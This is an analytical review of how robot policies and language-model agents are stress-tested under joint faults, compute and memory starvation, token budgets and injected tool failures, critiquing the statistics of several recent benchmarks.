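J-PARC compensates for a faulty joint without changing the VLA. A small network infers which joint is faulty from how the joints moved over the last six steps. A second network then corrects the direction and distance of the hand's movement. This second network learned from pairs of runs that began in the same state, one with a locked joint and one without faults. Whenever the hand in the locked-joint run strayed more than 2 centimetres from the fault-free path, the training example directed it back towards that path.

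These are the success rates for π0.5, which succeeded in 96.6 percent of runs without a fault:

| Faulty joint (0 = base, 6 = wrist) | Locked | Locked, with J-PARC | Friction × 300 | Friction × 300, with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
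| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Average | 48.4% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

When a joint was limited to 5 percent of its range, J-PARC raised average success from 61.3 to 64.7 percent. It did not lower success when there was no fault.

Many tasks are close to impossible when joint 1 or joint 3 is locked, so the researchers left both joints out of J-PARC's training. Including them also makes averages across all seven joints hard to interpret. Across the other five, J-PARC raised the success rate with a locked joint from 66.7 to 76.2 percent.

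Jo and colleagues argue that friction leaves the tasks physically possible, so the losses must come from the policy's failure to adapt. But the motor may barely have moved the joint at 300 times the normal friction. Success at that level was within 7 points of success with the joint locked for every joint except joint 1, and within about 2 points for four joints. If the joint barely moved, J-PARC's success with friction, which it was not trained on, shows less generalisation than it appears to. A solvability check like LIBERO-RIG's would help establish whether the tasks were still possible.

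Two simpler remedies did not work. The first was a standard geometric method that, given which joint was locked, computed how to bring the hand as close as possible to the policy's target. Average success fell slightly, from 48.4 to 46.8 percent. The second was Guo and colleagues' training method, which prepares a policy for noise in its commands and other perturbations. Its average success was 47.5 percent.

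On a physical arm moving a bowl, π0.5 failed every trial with joint 4 or 5 locked, but it succeeded in most trials with J-PARC. Locking these joints did the least harm in the simulation, which suggests that results for individual joints don't carry over to another arm. J-PARC needed fault-free example runs of the task, so an owner can't simply install it on a robot that has already broken.

### Several faults at once

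All three studies inject one fault per run, which makes the cause of a failure easy to identify but provides little evidence about combined faults. Suppose a policy completes 100 tasks without faults, but fails 20 of them with a shifted camera and 30 with a worn joint. If the policy with both faults fails exactly the tasks that it fails with either fault alone, it completes between 50 and 70. It completes 70 if all 20 tasks that fail with the shifted camera also fail with the worn joint, and 50 if the two sets of failed tasks don't overlap.

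The result could also be worse than 50, because one fault can remove the protection against another. OpenVLA-OFT probably tolerated a false hand position in LIBERO-RIG because its camera images showed the arm. If a second fault blurred those images, the false position might start to reduce its performance.

One of LIBERO-RIG's conditions combines two changes that interact. It runs the controller at 5 commands a second instead of 20, so the policy makes fewer decisions within the time limit and acts for longer on each image. π0.5 kept 50 percent of its clean success under this condition. Allowing four times as long raised this to 80 percent, and more frequent images without the extra time raised it to 89 percent. These remedies recovered 61 and 78 percent of the loss, which add up to more than 100 percent, so engineers can't simply add their effects.

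The order and duration of faults also matter. Jo and colleagues ran the arm with a locked joint and then released the joint. The longer it had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the robot was working again. If a second fault occurred during that recovery, the policy would already be in an unfamiliar position.

Guo and colleagues tested mixed perturbations, and their training method improved results by 10.4 percent. This is evidence that training can help with combinations, but it doesn't show that results for single faults predict results for combinations.

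Testing every combination of faults would require many more runs. LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations form 231 pairs. With three strengths for each fault and 200 runs per setting, testing every pair would take 415,800 runs per policy, about 31 times the present number. Testers could start with faults that share a cause. For example, a collision can bend a camera mount and damage a joint, and an overloaded processor can delay both images and commands.

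Testing each pair of faults would require four conditions: no fault, each fault alone, and both together. The interaction is the extra loss beyond the sum of the two separate losses. In the camera and joint example, 200 independent runs per condition would give an estimate of the interaction with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so only an interaction larger than about 11 points would be distinguishable from chance.

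## Too little computing power, memory or budget

A robot's processor can be overloaded even when no part of the robot is broken. Most robots run several programs on one small computer. One reads the cameras, another runs the policy, a third detects obstacles, and a fourth may send video to an operator. Starvation usually begins when one program takes more than its normal share of processor time, leaving too little for the others.

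Programs on the same processor core take turns, so each has to wait for the others. Separate cores often share a cache, a small, fast store next to the processor. One program's data can push another's out of the cache, and the displaced data then has to be fetched again from the slower main memory. All cores reach main memory through the same connection, which can move only a limited amount of data per second (its bandwidth). A program that moves a lot of data therefore slows other programs even if each has its own core. On a GPU, the chip that usually runs neural networks, a short calculation may have to wait for a long one to finish.

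These waits matter because a control loop has to finish within a fixed time. At 30 cycles a second, the robot has 33 milliseconds to read an image, compute a command and send it to the motors. If that takes 40 milliseconds, the command misses its deadline and the motors keep following the previous one. *Resource-Aware VLA-MPC Co-Location for Efficient Embodied AI* (2026) studies robots that run the policy on the same GPU as a fast controller, which smooths the policy's movements and runs 200 to 500 times a second. At 500 cycles a second, one policy call that occupied the whole GPU for 150 milliseconds would delay 75 controller updates. The paper's scheduler lets the policy and controller share the GPU, which reduces violations of its service targets by up to 38 percent compared with running them one after the other.

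### A core of its own does not protect a policy

*DeepPicar* (Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues, 2017) measured this kind of interference on a toy car with about $70 worth of parts. A small neural network turned camera images into steering angles. It had the same architecture as a network NVIDIA had used to steer a real car on public roads. Everything ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap four-core computer. One control cycle took 23 milliseconds when the network used all four cores and 46 when it used one.

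The researchers then gave the network one core and filled the other three with programs that did nothing but read or write large blocks of memory. The reading programs made the control cycle up to 1.6 times as long as its original 46 milliseconds, and the writing programs made it up to 11.6 times as long, or about half a second per steering command.

Less demanding programs slowed the steering network far less. When four copies of the network ran at once, each on its own core, each took only 24 percent longer. The phrase "three competing programs" in a test report could therefore mean a slight slowdown or a near standstill, depending on what the programs do.

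Bechtel and colleagues also traced the slowdown to contention for memory bandwidth. The network ran just as fast with a quarter of the cache as with all of it. Reserving part of the cache for each core didn't protect the network, but limiting the other programs' memory bandwidth did. On a more expensive computer, the network still took 2.3 times as long when it ran on the GPU and the other programs used only the CPU, because both drew on the same memory.

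All of these figures are timings. The paper says that a real car with the worst slowdown would crash, but nobody drove the toy car under that load. Delay may worsen steering, since an early prototype with 300 milliseconds of combined camera and motor delay steered worse than the later version with 50.

### When a language model takes the memory

Robots now often run a language model as well, which greatly increases competition for memory. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran one on the GPU of a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose processor and GPU share a single memory, while the processor did routine work such as mapping nearby obstacles. The processor's tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did without the language model. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the language model didn't slow them.

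A language model produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and reads nearly all its weights from memory for each one. One model in the study, with 8 billion weights, moves 15.2 gigabytes per token. The Spark's memory can deliver at most 273 gigabytes a second, so each token keeps the memory busy for at least 56 milliseconds. Some of the robot's processor tasks must finish within a similar time, 45 to 70 milliseconds.

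The ordinary command for pausing the language model takes effect only after the model has finished its current pass through all its layers. Using it whenever such a task ran still left the worst-affected task missing 85 percent of its deadlines.

Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, splits the pass into groups of layers and lets each group start only if the processor's tasks can afford the delay. For each task it keeps an estimate of the form

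$$T = a + \kappa C$$

where $T$ is the time the task takes, $a$ is the time it would take without the GPU's traffic, $C$ is the number of gigabytes the GPU moves in the meantime, and $\kappa$ is the delay per gigabyte. With a deadline $D$, the GPU may move $(D - a)/\kappa$ gigabytes. Suppose a task needs 30 milliseconds on its own, has a deadline of 45, and loses 3 milliseconds per gigabyte. The GPU may then move 5 gigabytes, about a third of what the 8-billion-weight model needs for one token, before it has to wait.

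Ripple was the only method compared that consistently kept missed deadlines within the target of 2 percent. Zhang and Ma also injected a shortage that Ripple had not been prepared for, by twice starting extra memory-reading programs during a 200-second run. The task that searches for nearby points missed 0.6 and 1.0 percent of its deadlines in those two periods. When they switched off updates to the estimates, the task missed 60 and 67 percent.

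### Why a cap on processor time can backfire

Linux can cap the share of processor time that a program receives, which makes it easy to protect other programs or to deliberately starve the capped one in a test. *ConfigBot* (Dwivedula, Modak and colleagues, 2025) shows why the effects of such a cap are hard to predict.

The main robot was Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. Its navigation software should send a new velocity command at least 35 times a second. When Spot had fewer cores or also ran an object detector, the rate fell to as little as a third of that, and Spot stumbled, paused on the way and couldn't settle at its destination. Under similar shortages, a wheeled robot hit obstacles and a robot arm moved jerkily. The paper lists these failures but not how often they happened. Much of the navigation software was also conventional rather than learned.

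Limiting the object detector to fewer processor cores, the obvious remedy, caused long delays. The detector starts a new thread, a separate strand of work, for every image. As the researchers cut its allowance from four cores to one and then to half a core, new images came in before the old threads had finished. Up to ten threads then shared the half core, and each image took more than two seconds to process, by which time the robot might have walked past whatever was in the picture.

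Caps also can't separate more useful work from less useful work within one program. For example, Spot's navigation program used the same threads to compute its velocity commands and to draw the planned path on a picture for the operator.

The researchers responded by dropping some of the images before they reached the detector. With caps alone, the most demanding navigation software always met its target, and the detector delivered 0.70 results a second. With caps and dropped images, navigation met its target 96 percent of the time, and the detector delivered 1.35 results a second. The caps therefore protected navigation but slowed the detector.

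If the capped program is the policy under test, halving its processor time can much more than double its delay, depending on whether its software works through old images or discards them. A tester who reports only "half a core" omits the most important measurement for the robot, which is how late the answers were, including the slowest ones.

Average processor load can hide a core that is close to its limit. In *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), a small computer ran three camera streams for a two-armed robot at an average load of 32 percent, but one core peaked at 98 percent. Passing the images to the software more directly lowered the peak load across all cores from 74 to 33 percent. The old method hadn't lost any images, so a check for missing frames would not have revealed the high load.

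### A bad camera and a busy processor

A robot can also have a degraded camera and an overloaded processor at the same time. In *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026) tested this with a program that chooses among four versions of an object detector, ranging from slow and thorough to fast and crude. For each camera image, it picks the best version that should finish before the deadline, so it has to estimate whether the processor is overloaded.

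The simpler of two policies estimates the probability of overload, $b_c$, from recent response times. The coupled policy also uses $b_f$, the probability that something is wrong with the camera image:

$$p = 1 - (1 - b_c)(1 - \kappa b_f)$$

Here $\kappa$ (unrelated to the one in Ripple) measures how strongly camera trouble predicts overload, and its value was about 0.8. If response times alone indicate a 10 percent chance of overload and the image is very probably degraded ($b_f = 0.9$), the coupled estimate is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.28$, or about 75 percent. The program can then switch to a faster detector before the slowdown appears in its response times.

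Roy and colleagues replayed recorded drives and made overload occur mostly when the camera was degraded. In fog, the simpler policy missed 42.3 percent of deadlines and the coupled policy missed 32.9 percent. When they applied the same amount of overload on a fixed schedule unrelated to the camera, the two policies missed exactly the same percentage of deadlines in every weather condition.

An exact zero is unusual in a noisy experiment. The researchers fit $\kappa$ to a separate sample of each recording, so $\kappa$ may have come out as zero when the two stresses were unrelated, and the two policies are identical when $\kappa$ is zero. Either way, a tester who ran camera faults and overload at unrelated times would have rated the policies as equal. The fault profile therefore has to specify how often the two faults overlap, as well as include both in the same run. In the fog recording, only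 1.9 percent of images were degraded, so faults scheduled independently would rarely have overlapped.

The improvement had a drawback, because the coupled policy chose cruder detectors more often in fog. Its agreement with the most thorough detector was 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for the simpler policy. A test that counted only missed deadlines would favour a program that always picks the crudest detector.

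Roy and colleagues looked for a link between fog and overload in eight real bad-weather recordings, using three measures of workload. None of the 24 tests confirmed one. They ran everything on a single computer from recordings, so their result covers only timing, not how a robot would behave.

There is better evidence that overload coincides with heavy traffic. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, found that the Apollo driving software responded more slowly the more vehicles there were within 25 metres. They also delayed its commands in simulation by increasing amounts until the car crashed:

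| Situation | Speed | Distance | Delay at which the car crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 622 ms |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 35 km/h | 10.0 m | 411 ms |
| Vehicle cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
| Hidden road user appears | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

In Liu and colleagues' baseline measurements, the software took 74 milliseconds on average and 203 in the worst case. The average is short enough for all four situations, but the worst case is too long for the last one. They reduced the worst case to 124 milliseconds, and they report that their changes avoid 93 percent of accidents in Apollo. A starvation test for a driving system should therefore put the heaviest load in the busiest scenes.

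### From late answers to failed tasks

Few studies limit a learned robot policy's computing power and then count how many tasks it completes. The *DeepPicar* and *Ripple* experiments measured only timing. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Offload or Overload*, although they limited computing power by using weaker computers rather than by running competing programs. They trained π0.5 to pass a roll of tape from one robot arm to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds. Computers small enough to fit on a robot slowed this kind of model only moderately, but even that slowdown lowered its accuracy by 50 percent.

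The time limit may explain part of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues found almost the same success rate with fast and slow computers in their cup task, but the arm took about 70 seconds with the slowest computer. With a 70-second limit, many of those successes would have counted as failures.

Too little memory can stop a robot from running its software at all. Pohland and colleagues could not fit all the models a mobile robot needs for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects into an onboard computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. Moving the models to a server solves that problem but creates others. A few tens of milliseconds of extra network delay lowered the accuracy of robot arms by more than 10 percent, and compressing the camera images to save bandwidth lowered it by nearly 20 percent. Robots that share a server also slow one another down.

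To estimate how overload affects task success, testers could record a policy's response times on an overloaded computer and inject the same delays into a benchmark. If other programs on the computer slowed π0.5 on its GPU as much as they slowed the network in *DeepPicar*, a 150-millisecond call would take 345 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues measured how delay affects success with moving targets, but only tested delays up to 250 milliseconds. Replayed delays would understate the harm if the overload also slowed the camera software and the motor controller.

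### Agents that run out of tokens

Language-model agents run short of different resources than robots do. Developers limit an agent's tokens and tool calls because they cost money, and its time because someone is waiting for the result. Its context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, is also limited, and one oversized tool result can fill it. Unlike a robot short of computing power, an agent with a fixed token budget doesn't slow down as it uses up the budget. It can work normally until the agent stack stops it, possibly before it has produced anything useful.

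In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents far too few tokens to read and label each item themselves. Each agent had to label between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by judging how well a product matched a shopper's search. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, or fewer than two tokens per item. (Output tokens counted double, and input that the model had recently processed counted as a tenth.) The agent therefore had to write a program or train a small model to do the labelling within the budget. A tool showed the remaining budget, and the instructions warned that the run would end when it was used up.

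Ten models attempted three tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 21 ended when the budget ran out, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the language model one after another. The budget ran out soon afterwards.

These agents may have planned badly, or they may have been unable to do the task at any price. To find out, the researchers repeated the 21 runs without the stop, while still telling the agents about the budget. These are some of the average scores, which include any run that had not hit the limit:

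| Agent and task | With the stop | Without the stop | Compared with labelling items one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, spotting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | better |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, spotting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | about 86% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | about 49% |

The last column compares the score without the stop to the score the same model achieved on a sample when it could read every item itself. The budget accounts for most of the shortfall in the first three rows but little of it in the last, because even without the stop the agent scored only half as high as the model did when reading every item.

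Across all 60 runs, removing the stop seems to have changed almost nothing. With the stop, 48 runs scored below the range expected from the model's item-by-item labelling, and without it 47 did. However, this count doesn't show whether a run improved but stayed below the range, even if its score doubled.

The gains in the table may also be somewhat too large. The researchers repeated only the 21 runs that had hit the limit. Many of these had gone badly, and a second attempt at a bad run tends to be better by luck alone. Repeating the same runs with the limit still enforced would have shown how much of the improvement came from luck.

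The rerun also can't show what good planning would have achieved with 5 million tokens, since the agents could use more. A simple comparison program gives some idea: it used 5 million tokens to have a cheap language model label a random sample, then trained two small models on the labels. The better of the two models beat 31 of the 60 agent runs, so many runs did worse than was possible within the budget.

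Some agents failed with most of their token budget unused, so counting only the runs that exhausted their budget would leave out these failures. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the file of 2.6 million products and searches, and the tool showed the first 49 lines with a note that the output was cut off. The agent concluded that there were only 49 items, labelled them and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

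### Telling an agent what it may spend

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) tested a milder shortage on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for corrections. In one condition, the pair had six rounds, no token limit and no updates on their usage. In the other, they had three rounds, 50,000 tokens and regular usage updates. Average use was 34,606 tokens in the first condition and 3,461 in the second, a 90 percent drop. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

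The token limit itself can't have contributed much to the saving, because the average run with a limit used only 7 percent of the tokens allowed. The lower cap on rounds and the updates are more likely causes, and the experiment changed both at once. Much of the 90 percent saving also came from the limits preventing a few runs with extremely high token use. Without limits, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so there must have been a handful of such runs.

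With 70 problems and a reported p-value of 0.13, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2, so it does not show that the saving came without a loss in performance.

In another experiment, Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles with three combinations of time limit and reasoning effort:

| Time limit | Reasoning effort | Solved | Timed out |
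|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | none | 70% | 26% |
| 60 s | low | 76% | 14% |
| 90 s | medium | 86% | 10% |

The model solved more puzzles with more reasoning and a longer time limit. If every timeout counted as a failure, it solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished within 30 seconds and 43 of the 45 it finished within 90, so nearly all the loss under the shortest limit came from running out of time. The puzzles that timed out may have been harder, so a longer limit without extra reasoning might not have been enough to solve them all. The experiment didn't test that condition, which would have separated the effect of time from the effect of reasoning effort.

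Earlier methods that Ye and Tan summarise suggest that telling a model its budget helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to it. TALE, which includes a token budget in the instructions, cut token use by 68 percent and accuracy by less than 5 percent, but models often overran very tight budgets. In tests of BATS (2025), a method for agents that call tools, a larger allowance of tool calls improved results only when agents also kept track of what was left.

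A budget test should therefore vary separately whether the agent knows the limit and whether the agent stack enforces it. An agent that does well only when it knows the limit can plan around it. If an agent knows the limit but does much better when the limit isn't enforced, it probably planned badly or the budget was too small. Running a simple program with the same budget can help show which.

An agent can exceed even an enforced token limit, because the agent stack can't count all the tokens a model call uses until the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's runs, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. Testers should report both the limit and the tokens each run actually used, just as they should report both a robot's share of the processor and its actual delays.

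## Failing tools, at chosen rates and at rates taken from incident reports

An agent with tokens to spare can still fail because a tool it needs doesn't work. To test for this, researchers have to choose how often tools fail, in what way and for how long. Gupta chose to make roughly one call in six fail. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on problems people had reported with real tools.

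The faults taken from incident reports lowered the agents' average score by 60 percent, while most agents tested with faults at chosen rates lost 10 percent or less. This gap is weak evidence about the agents, because the tests injected faults in very different ways.

### Six points on a surface

Gupta's benchmark, ReliabilityBench, describes an agent with a function $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, which Gupta calls the reliability surface. It is the probability, averaged over tasks, that the agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of a task when the tester rewords the task with intensity $\varepsilon$ and injects faults with intensity $\lambda$.

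Comparing $R$ at different values of $k$ separates random failures from tasks that an agent can't do. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs. If every run is equally risky, it succeeds twice in a row 81 percent of the time and eight times in a row 43 percent of the time. If it always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, $R$ stays at 90 percent however large $k$ gets. A company could give that tenth task to a person, but it can't do the same with random failures because it doesn't know in advance which runs will fail.

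At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tester swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions of a request. At 0.2, the request also contains paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The agent must still reach the same final state, but may take different steps.

The setting $\lambda = 0.2$ makes 17.5 percent of tool calls go wrong, according to the paper's printed configuration. Half of these faults are timeouts and temporary rate limits, in which a tool refuses a call because it has received too many. Another fifth are incomplete responses. A retry can overcome all of these. The remaining 30 percent are outdated data or data in a changed format. Account suspensions appear only in a harsher profile that Gupta didn't run.

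He compared two agent designs on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. ReAct alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews what went wrong and revises its approach. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model, rewording lowered the success rate from 96.9 to 88.1 percent. Faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percent for ReAct and 10 percent for Reflexion. With the strongest rewording and faults together, 84.0 percent of tasks succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-4o performed about as well as Gemini at 82 times the cost.

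Gupta measured the surface at six points, combining three levels of rewording with two levels of faults and using only $k = 2$. Both models were already on sale in December 2024, so the success rates are also weak evidence about current agents.

The finer comparisons are unreliable because each setting had only 20 tasks, each attempted twice. Gupta tested some fault types separately and concluded that rate limits do the most harm. The agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

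Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the surface's slope as a loss of 0.38 for ReAct and 0.50 for Reflexion per 0.1 increase in $\lambda$, which would mean losses of 76 and 100 percentage points at $\lambda = 0.2$. The reported losses of 7.5 and 10 percent correspond to slopes of about 0.04 and 0.05, so the stated slopes are ten times too steep.

It's also unclear how much of these losses came from faults alone. The success rates for the original wording appear to combine runs with and without faults, and they show ReAct failing only two of 80 runs. Even if both failures occurred in the 40 runs with faults, ReAct's loss there would be only 5 points. The reported 7.5 percent must therefore come at least partly from reworded tasks, where the agent faced both faults and new wording.

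The 480 runs with Gemini cost 12 cents, so more runs would have been cheap. Detecting a real difference of 2.5 points between the two designs' losses would take roughly 4,500 runs of each design with faults and another 4,500 of each without. At Gupta's prices, those 18,000 runs would cost less than five dollars, but a tester would also have to write many more than 20 tasks.

### Longer tasks meet more faults

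If each tool call fails independently with probability $p$, a task that takes $n$ calls meets at least one fault with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a fault rate of 20 percent per call, a two-call task hits at least one fault 36 percent of the time and a five-call task 67 percent of the time. In ReliabilityBench, scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 calls and travel tasks 5.4. Travel tasks were therefore much more likely to hit a fault under the same fault profile, and they were already harder without faults.

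The next table shows how much this matters for an agent that overcomes four out of five faults and otherwise never makes a mistake. Its success rate is $(1 - 0.2 \times 0.2)^n$:

| Tool calls in the task | Chance of at least one fault | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 92% |
| 5 | 67% | 82% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 44% |

The agent handles each fault equally well in every row. A 44 percent success rate at a 20 percent fault rate could therefore come from an agent that handles faults well on long tasks or one that handles them badly on short tasks. The measure also puts careful agents at a disadvantage, because checking a result with a second call exposes them to another possible fault.

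The share of faults an agent overcomes is a fairer basis for comparison. Gupta reports that ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67 percent). If the two designs were equally good at recovering, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The counts also seem to cover only visible faults, such as timeouts and rate limits. With faults in 17.5 percent of calls and about four calls per task, each design should have met nearly 90 faults. About half of those would have been timeouts or rate limits, which is close to the 47 and 52 reported.

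A tester could also inject exactly one fault into every run, at a randomly chosen call. This is better for comparing agents, and it makes comparisons between short and long tasks fair because every task gets the same number of faults. But it doesn't imitate an unreliable service, where longer tasks run into more faults, so a fixed fault rate is better for predicting how often an agent will fail with a particular service.

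### Faults that rarely reach the agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, found that most agents perform almost as well when tools fail. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

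Their measure of fault robustness is the robustness ratio with an upper limit of 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ and $\text{Acc}_0$ are the success rates with and without faults. The injector selects 20 percent of calls. Of the faults, 30 percent are timeouts, 25 percent are server errors, 20 percent are rate limits and 15 percent are network errors. The remaining 10 percent are incomplete, unreadable or empty responses. Prompt robustness is the same ratio for reworded tasks. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

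Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists fault scores between 0.81 and 1.00 for 15 agents. The average is 0.97, and eight agents have a perfect score. The scores for rewordings range from 0.76 to 0.96 and average 0.86. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures well but are still sensitive to wording, a result they call counterintuitive.

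Rewordings separate the better agents more clearly than faults do. The twelve agents with fault scores of at least 0.95 range from 0.80 to 0.96 on rewordings. But across all 15 agents, the two scores vary by about the same amount, because the other three did noticeably worse under faults.

The comparison is also unfair because the doses differ. Every run in the rewording test had a reworded task, but few runs in the fault test may have had a fault that the agent could see. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times before the agent learns of any problem. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

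$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

or about one call in 48. The other selected calls return the correct result after a delay of at most 0.3 seconds.

If the actual software works the same way, an agent has a 10 percent chance of encountering a fault in a task with five calls, instead of 67 percent. An agent that gave up at every fault would still score 0.90. With ten calls it would score 0.81, as low as any agent on the dashboard. The high scores could therefore mean that the agents recover very well or that they rarely encountered a fault. Including automatic retries is reasonable because they are common in real software, but a test that includes them measures the agent and its retry software together, and it needs to report how many faults reached the agent.

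The formula caps the score at 1, so an agent that solves 20 tasks without faults and 25 with them gets the same score as one that solves 20 both times. The cap prevents a lucky result from looking like a benefit of faults, but it also hides how much luck affects the results. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solves 16.7 percent of its tasks but has a perfect fault score. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists this small, older Anthropic model with 20.5 percent accuracy on τ-bench and perfect scores for both faults and rewordings.

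Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page gives a fault score of 0.806 on the same benchmark. With an accuracy of 42.3 percent, that score corresponds to a loss of about 8 percentage points. The 26 tasks were run five times each, for a total of 130 runs. Even if there were another 130 runs under faults, a loss of that size could easily be due to chance.

Another weakness is that some rewordings change how hard a task is. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and then asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. Other rewordings could lose a detail. The researchers removed formatting errors and very short versions, but they don't describe checking that the meaning stayed the same.

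### A fault profile from public complaints

Faults injected at a chosen rate may not resemble those that agents meet in use. To investigate this, Iannillo and colleagues turned to GitHub, where many developers publish their software and discuss its problems. They collected 1,774 repositories of MCP tools and, from each, up to 200 recent issues (usually problem reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). Each issue or pull request and its comments form a thread.

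After removing duplicates, threads about building the software and threads in other languages, they had 57,240 threads. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted these by type and duration of failure. About 42,400 described no failure, and 13,824 described one clearly enough to use in the fault profile. These are the six types:

| Type of failure | What the injector does | Share of the profile |
|---|---|---|
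| Error message | returns an error instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | replaces about a third of the words with random values | 13.7% |
| No answer | never responds | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | returns the wrong type of data, such as a number for text | 4.0% |
| Delay | waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Each type can be permanent, intermittent or transient, which makes 18 combinations. The injector picks each combination in proportion to how often it occurred in the threads. Permanent faults make up 91.3 percent of the profile, intermittent ones 8.0 percent and transient ones less than 1 percent.

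Two researchers independently labelled 117 threads to check the sorting, and a third settled their disagreements. The paper reports high agreement, 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for its duration, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It's unclear whether these figures compare the researchers with each other or with GPT-4o. If they compare only the researchers, they don't show how often GPT-4o was wrong.

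A larger problem is that people report some faults far more readily than others. Someone will eventually report a tool that fails every time, but hardly anyone reports one that times out once and then works. Suppose 900 of 1,000 faults are transient and the other 100 permanent. If users report 1 percent of the transient faults and 90 percent of the permanent ones, the developer receives 9 reports of transient faults and 90 of permanent ones. Permanent faults then make up 91 percent of the reports but only 10 percent of the faults.

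These numbers are invented, but they show that most real incidents could be transient even if the mined figure is correct. Iannillo had said that most production incidents are transient in *ChaosLLM*, an earlier and much smaller study, but he gave no data, so neither his claim nor the mined figure settles the question. Iannillo and colleagues also cite a study of 520 software faults from space missions, in which 61.4 percent were of a kind that engineers can reliably reproduce. They consider the two results similar in shape, although 61 percent is well below 91.

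The reports also don't show how often any tool call fails. A thread about a bug that affected a million calls counts as much as one about a bug that affected three. The researchers acknowledge this bias and call their profile a stress test, which is fair. The word "realistic" in the paper's title fits the types of faults better than their durations.

### When every tool stays broken

The experiment ran the 25 tasks with three seeds, three agent stacks and two models under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Faults were active in 450 runs, most of which still produced an answer. The overall score fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. It still fell by 57 percent among runs that finished both with and without faults, so the overall drop came mainly from worse answers rather than missing ones.

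Much of this drop comes from how the injector applies permanent faults. It draws one of the 18 combinations at the first tool call of a run. If the draw is a permanent fault, the fault affects that call and every later one, whichever tool the agent uses. The most likely draw, with a weight of 65.6 percent, is a permanent error message, which makes every tool call in the run return an error.

In most cases the planning stack responded to an error by trying a different tool, which is normally sensible but couldn't help here. The profile is also harsher than the reports it is based on, because a complaint that one function always returns an error doesn't imply that every other function on the same server is broken.

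A rough calculation shows how little room there was for skill. Permanent error messages and permanent silence together make up 72.6 percent of the draws. Imagine an agent that answers only from tool results and does as well as usual whenever its tools respond at all. It would average

$$(1 - 0.726) \times 8.08 \approx 2.2$$

The real agents scored 3.23, probably because they got credit for things they already knew. The 60 percent loss therefore mostly measures how often the test made the tools unusable, and doesn't show how well the agents would have recovered where recovery was possible.

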